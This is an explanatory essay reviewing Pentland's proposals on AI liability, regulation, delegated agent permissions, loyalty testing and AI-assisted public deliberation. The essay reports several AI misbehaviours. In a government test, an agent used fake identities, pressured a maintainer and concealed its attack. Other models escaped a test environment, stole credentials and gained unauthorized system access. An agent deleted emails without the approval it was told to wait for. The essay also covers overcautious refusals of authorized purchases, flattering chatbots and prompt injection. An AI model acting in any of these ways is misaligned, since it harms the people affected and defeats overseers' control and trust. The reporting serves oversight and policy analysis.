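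Even a complete log may not explain why a system acted as it did. Kolt (2026, Notre Dame Law Review) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt's remedy still resembles Pentland's in calling for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability.

### Liability and the electrical cord

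Under Pentland's plan, whoever sells an AI service would pay for the harm it causes, and audit trails would make compensation easy to collect. The SuperDataScience host listed "strict liability" among the book's proposals, which would make sellers pay even if they had been careful. Pentland prefers this to writing detailed rules early. According to the Secure Talk Podcast, he thinks audit trails and liability matter more than "premature regulation".

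Pentland's model for AI regulation is electricity. He says very few laws cover electricity itself, but a builder who installs the wrong wiring can expect a lawsuit. Standards grew as people learned what caused fires and shocks. American electrical cords carry a tag from UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against safety standards. Pentland says companies that meet these standards face fewer lawsuits and less bad press.

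But UL tests a product's design before the manufacturer puts UL's mark on it. American states and cities also write electrical codes into law, and inspectors commonly check new wiring before anyone uses it. Cars, his other example, must meet federal safety standards before they go on sale. In both industries, people learned from accidents, as he says, and then used those lessons to require checks in advance.

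Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, reject the idea that general law is enough. They dispute the argument, made by the American judge Frank Easterbrook in the 1990s, that the internet needed its own body of law no more than horses did. They say AI is different because it is opaque, acts autonomously and can create risks for whole systems. The electricity comparison is weakest on risks to whole systems, because a faulty cord endangers one house, whereas many agents reacting to the same signal could endanger a market.

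### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties in advance. It requires risk assessments, human oversight and audit trails in high-stakes areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to *Unlimited Liability* in The Pennsylvania Gazette. Providers must also show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, although in most areas they may assess the system themselves.

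Pentland says he presented his alternative to the Club de Madrid, a group of former presidents and prime ministers. Many of those present were, by his account, European Commission leaders or regulators, and they told him, "you're too Anglo-Saxon," presumably referring to the common-law practice of letting courts work out responsibility case by case. He concedes that his approach may not suit Europe but thinks it would work in much of the world, because trading partners already broadly agree on what counts as a broken contract.

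The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. The AI Act requires logs but does not make them public. A separate EU directive adopted in 2024 extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The two sides disagree mainly about when to regulate. European lawmakers had to predict which uses would be dangerous and may have been wrong, while Pentland would wait for evidence, which can mean waiting until someone has been hurt.

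California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires less than either. Its main duties fall on the largest developers of the most advanced models, though Pentland describes it as making "all big companies" publish their safety procedures. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

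Pentland told Stanford HAI that the law was only the "zeroeth step". It reveals what companies promise to do, but he also wants audits of what their systems do, with the results made public. Researchers could then compare promises with behavior and learn which safety measures work and which are, as he told SuperDataScience, "just hot air". The law also focuses on catastrophes, while Pentland is mostly concerned with everyday uses of AI.

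### When damages do not deter

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and its product has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, a tenth of what the precaution costs, and it has no financial reason to buy it.

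Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, because an insurer can inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices, but insurers can also pay only so much. American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared compensation fund, but it also caps their liability. Regulators still license reactors before they run. If an AI accident could kill many people, compensation would likewise be a poor substitute for preventing it.

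Courts also need a victim who can show who caused the harm. Much of the damage in the history Pentland recounts does not meet that requirement. Nobody could easily have sued a software company over the loss of a town's credit union. The bank run he describes might also have no obvious defendant if thousands of agents each acted legally and reasonably in withdrawing money. *Trusted AI* therefore goes well beyond audit trails and lawsuits and proposes regulation by design, in which engineers would make payment and trading networks safe before agents become ubiquitous.

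### The case for checking before release

The best evidence for testing models before public release comes from an incident in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic.

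In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. Some instructions also misled agents into believing that the exercise had no permitted solution, although the behavior also appeared in some runs without that mistake. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

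In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up that examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about model behavior and oversight. In September AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive, and AISI concluded that the deception emerged as the agent pursued its task. This is hard to reconcile with Pentland's description of generative AI as playing back combinations of stories, and with his expectation that the trouble will come from how people choose to use it.

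The incident also exposes gaps in Pentland's legal plan. The attack failed, so no one could claim much in damages. He would hold the seller of an AI service responsible, but this model was in a government test, in a configuration that was not for sale. The Record reported that this and similar disclosures had raised questions about liability and containment. If the same behavior had first appeared after release, many copies might have been running at once, and the next maintainer might have approved the code.

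Pentland could reply that good records made the inquiry possible, since AISI's staff reconstructed the 19 actions from transcripts of the runs. But an alert about unusual network traffic came only after the agent had begun acting, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. The agent also tried to disguise its activity, which is a reason to store audit trails where the system they describe cannot alter them.

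Testing AI can also endanger outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a mistake in setting up a test environment. Beyond sellers, Pentland's rules on records and liability could apply to laboratories and evaluators, giving them a reason to contain their experiments.

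He already favors testing technology before everyone depends on it. He told SuperDataScience about "living labs", in which a town might agree to test an AI transport system, and about simulated populations on which researchers could try designs first. If a simulation goes badly wrong, he said, "at least you haven't killed somebody." These trials are voluntary, and to address the danger AISI found, he would have to make some compulsory, at least for models whose mistakes could cost more than their developers can pay.

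## How does Pentland want AI agents and public discussion tools to work?

Pentland thinks AI should inform people and leave decisions to them. One example he gave SuperDataScience is the "AI buddy", a modest program that reads the manuals and newsletters employees never get to and tells them how other departments handle similar work. If people learn mostly by watching others, as he argues, the buddy gives them more examples to learn from.

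In the same December 2025 interview, he advised against letting AI make decisions for at least several years, because it was not reliable enough. Companies were already selling agents that made decisions. In April 2025, Amazon had introduced Buy for Me, which purchases products from other companies' websites. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), reports that by August 2026 agents were transacting and negotiating for millions of consumers. Even an agent that only books a cheap flight has to weigh price against layovers and departure times. Following Pentland's advice therefore requires a way to mark which decisions a person has handed over, and he has worked on one.

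### Giving an agent limited permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Pentland co-authored, describes authenticated delegation, which would let a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

Suppose a traveler wants an agent to book a flight to Denver for no more than $400. The traveler could put a credit card number and the budget in the prompt. But the agent might ignore the budget, or hidden instructions on a web page might lead the agent to spend the money elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. South and colleagues instead give the agent a credential made of three digital records, called tokens.

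The traveler first logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which signs a token confirming who the traveler is. The traveler then registers the agent with the provider, which issues a second token identifying the agent and describing its abilities and limits. Finally, the traveler signs a third token, called the delegation token. It refers to the other two by codes computed from their contents, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It also lists what the agent may do, in this case buy one ticket from certain airlines for up to $400 before midnight.

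When the agent tries to book, the airline checks that the tokens are genuine, belong together and have not expired, and that the traveler has not withdrawn permission. It then compares the purchase with the list. The card number stays in the traveler's account with the airline, where the agent cannot read it. If the ticket costs $380, the airline charges the card and logs the purchase under the agent's identity. If it costs $450, the airline's software rejects the sale. No prompt can change that, because the software only compares two numbers.

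The traveler depends on the airline to enforce the limit, and South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outsiders is a weak point. An airline also sees only its own sales. If the agent bought a $380 ticket from each of two airlines, each purchase would be within the limit, but the traveler would owe $760. Only someone who sees every purchase, such as the card issuer, can cap the total.

Few people will want to write formal permissions themselves, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a plain request into precise rules for the user to review. They do not trust plain-language instructions alone. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that such instructions failed in February 2026, when an AI security researcher at Meta told an agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, and it deleted emails anyway. An email service that let the agent read messages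 but not delete them would have prevented this.

Credentials restrain an agent only if it cannot obtain others that allow it to do more. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment, stole credentials and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. The traveler's signing key would have to be inaccessible to the agent, which could otherwise write its own permissions.

The scheme also poses a privacy risk, because an identity provider that helps verify every transaction can learn which services a person's agents use. South and colleagues discuss an alternative credential that reveals only the facts a service needs. A related proposal, the Human Context Protocol, applies the same idea to personal preferences. People would keep their preferences in a store they control and show each AI system only the relevant part.

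### Testing for loyalty

An agent that has a user's permission to act may still not act in the user's interest. Suppose two equally convenient flights cost $250 and $390, and the agent's maker earns a commission on the second. An agent that booked the $390 flight would pass all of the airline's checks.

Pentland leads the Loyal Agents Initiative at Stanford, which works with Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, on AI agents that serve their users rather than a seller. The project also aims to find out which existing agents do this and which, as he told SuperDataScience, "are just fleecing you".

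The initiative commissioned a legal study from Daniel "Dazza" Greenwood, one of South's co-authors. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. All four left users with most of the risk of relying on the product. Even Consumer Reports, the project's partner, states in its user agreement that it has no fiduciary relationship with its users.

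Greenwood proposes that companies selling agents promise specific, checkable behavior in their contracts. A company might promise that no commission will influence a recommendation without the user's knowledge. Users could then try to enforce the promise as an ordinary contract, whether or not courts decide that AI companies are fiduciaries. Software companies that serve law firms already accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers need them to keep clients' communications privileged.

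To test whether a model could keep such promises, Greenwood assembled 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, responded to each scenario after receiving a prompt that set out its duties and the user's spending rules. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared the responses with descriptions of what a faithful agent should do, and passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones. In most of the failures, GPT-4o mini was too cautious and refused purchases or other transactions that the user had authorized.

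Only three scenarios tested whether the model resisted conflicts of interest. It passed all three, but an agent that gave in half the time would also pass all three in one attempt out of eight. The tests may also have been too easy. In Greenwood's example, the request mentions that the agent can earn a 3 percent commission on certain televisions, and the prompt already includes instructions on how to treat commissions. A company that wanted to steer its customers would leave out both. Greenwood treats the results as a baseline for the method, since the initiative had no prototype ready to test.

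The model did give users a chance to confirm or correct the transaction in all 47 responses, which fits Pentland's rule that people should decide. But South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they approve them without reading. A traveler may also gladly confirm the $390 flight if it is the only one they see.

### Loyalty by contract or by law

A contract binds only the companies that choose to offer it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy agents, starting with health care and finance. These companies would have to:

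- disclose commissions and other business ties that could influence the agent
- avoid steering users toward their own products or partners against users' interests
- get informed consent before using data for anything beyond the user's instructions
- get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure is not enough, because users often cannot see the options an agent passed over. Private lawsuits would not be enough either, because a traveler who never hears about the $250 flight will not sue, and $140 is too little to cover a lawyer's fees. Greenwood's contracts have the same problem unless someone other than the user audits the agent.

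Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that would cover more of the economy. The June 2026 discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would let people appoint an agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense and would have to keep records of its actions that the user could inspect. Companies offering agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

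The draft is stricter than the Stanford brief about data. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let a company use an agent's data for advertising with the user's informed consent, but the draft forbids this and does not let users waive the ban. The draft is less direct about responsibility, though. The brief places the duty on companies because software has no assets to pay damages with. The draft places most duties on the agent, requires its provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and attributes violations to the provider if they form a pattern. It might therefore be hard to hold the company responsible for a single disloyal booking.

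The draft would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable permissions, much like those South and colleagues describe. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it does not require companies to use these standards, and propose making compliance a condition of FTC registration.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, notes that the bill keeps the ban on waiving the agent's duties but does not settle who pays when an authorized agent makes a mistake. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Pentland's proposal to hold the seller of an AI service liable for harm would give courts a starting point, but they would still have to decide whether a vague request had authorized the price. The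 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Discussion without followers

Pentland and his colleagues built deliberation.io, an open-source website for public discussion of decisions that people make together. Participants post opinions but cannot gain followers, so nobody gets a larger audience by being loud. The site limits how often each person can post and has no direct replies, which tend to start fights. It verifies participants' identities but lets them use pseudonyms. Everyone can see a map of the group's opinions, and an AI system summarizes the main themes and disagreements.

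The city of Washington, D.C., used the site to ask residents how government should use AI. Pentland told Stanford HAI that residents wanted agents to help them deal with bureaucracy by filling out forms, telling them when things were ready and catching mistakes. He said elsewhere that none of the experts involved had expected this. He did not say how many people took part or how the city recruited them, so their answer may not represent all residents. The city would also have a conflict of interest if it supplied the agents, because an agent loyal to residents would look for every benefit they were entitled to, which would cost the city money.

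In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland propose four principles for discussion tools. AI should preserve people's ability to make up their own minds, encourage respect between opponents, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and support active citizenship without replacing it. They also argue that language models should not be directly involved in formal democratic decisions.

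Their main argument for using AI is that it makes good discussion affordable on a large scale. Citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, partly because they need venues and trained facilitators. Software could do much of the facilitators' work for thousands of people at once. It could prompt participants to reflect on their reasons, group and summarize what they write, and moderate abusive posts.

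How the software groups opinions affects which ones people notice. Suppose 80 participants belong to one camp and 20 to another. In the larger camp, 90 percent support one proposal, as do 10 percent of the smaller camp, for a total of 74 people. A second proposal has the support of 65 percent of each camp, or 65 people. A simple count would rank the first proposal higher, but a "bridging" method, which rewards agreement across camps, would favor the second. Enríquez and colleagues approve of using AI to find such agreement among statements that people have written, but worry about AI writing the consensus itself.

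### What the experiments found

Pentland told SuperDataScience that showing people what everyone thinks "just destroys polarization", because they stop judging the other side by its loudest members. A study he co-authored (Braley et al., 2023) supports a more modest claim. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 American partisans, the researchers showed some participants that their opponents valued democratic norms more than the participants had thought. Those participants became more committed to the norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. The researchers gave them this information in a survey, so the study did not test a discussion site.

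Two later working papers come closer. Enríquez and colleagues report that showing partisans an accurate picture of how opinions were distributed increased their agreement with each other and their willingness to act together. In a separate experiment, people became less extreme after an AI system asked them to explain their views and added no arguments of its own. The paper gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for either experiment, so readers cannot judge from it how large or certain the effects are.

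Correcting false beliefs about opponents also does not resolve real disagreements. Pentland says most Americans agree even about abortion. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, a clear majority of 63 percent said it should be legal in all or most cases. But 36 percent said it should be illegal in all or most cases, and removing loud accounts would not persuade them.

He also says, without naming a study, that people in his experiments liked AI summaries "twice as well" as human ones. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in research led by Google DeepMind, found a smaller advantage. Their AI system drafted statements of common ground from participants' opinions and revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but Enríquez and colleagues are wary of letting AI write the consensus, as this system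 did.

The evidence is better for a tool that helps people phrase what they want to say. Argyle and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people to discuss gun policy online with people who disagreed with them. In some conversations, a language model suggested more considerate wordings, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect opposing views, without changing their opinions on guns.

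### Flattery, minority views and over-reliance

Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models tend to flatter users by agreeing with them. In experiments they cite, agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views. Participants thought a chatbot was unbiased if it agreed with them and biased if it disagreed, although both kinds were equally slanted. Popularity is therefore a poor measure of a discussion tool, and Enríquez and colleagues call for measuring deliberative quality instead. By that standard, Pentland's claim that people like AI summaries twice as much is weak evidence that the summaries are good.

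Summaries can also leave people out. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that language models underrepresent minority opinions and that the order of the comments affects the result. Pentland acknowledged "a little bit of room for bias" but thought models were very good at the task. Organizers could shuffle the comments and summarize them several times to see whether the results change. That would not reveal a view the model leaves out every time, so participants also need a way to report when a summary misrepresents or ignores them, as the paper recommends.

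The third danger is that people will let AI form their opinions for them. Language models can shift political views about as effectively as human writers, so a tool meant to help people think could easily push them toward a conclusion. Enríquez and colleagues suggest making AI help optional, offering several choices instead of one recommendation, and deliberately leaving some of the work to the user. An agent can do all the work of filling out a housing form without harming its user, but someone who skips the work of understanding a neighbor's objection misses much of the benefit of discussing it.

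Personal agents could blur that distinction by joining the discussion on their owners' behalf. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces meant for people could admit agents linked to verified humans, but Enríquez and colleagues do not want AI to speak for citizens. Authenticated delegation would let a discussion site recognize declared agents and refuse their posts. It would not detect an agent that logged in with its owner's password, which is how Genasci Smith and colleagues say agents currently identify themselves.
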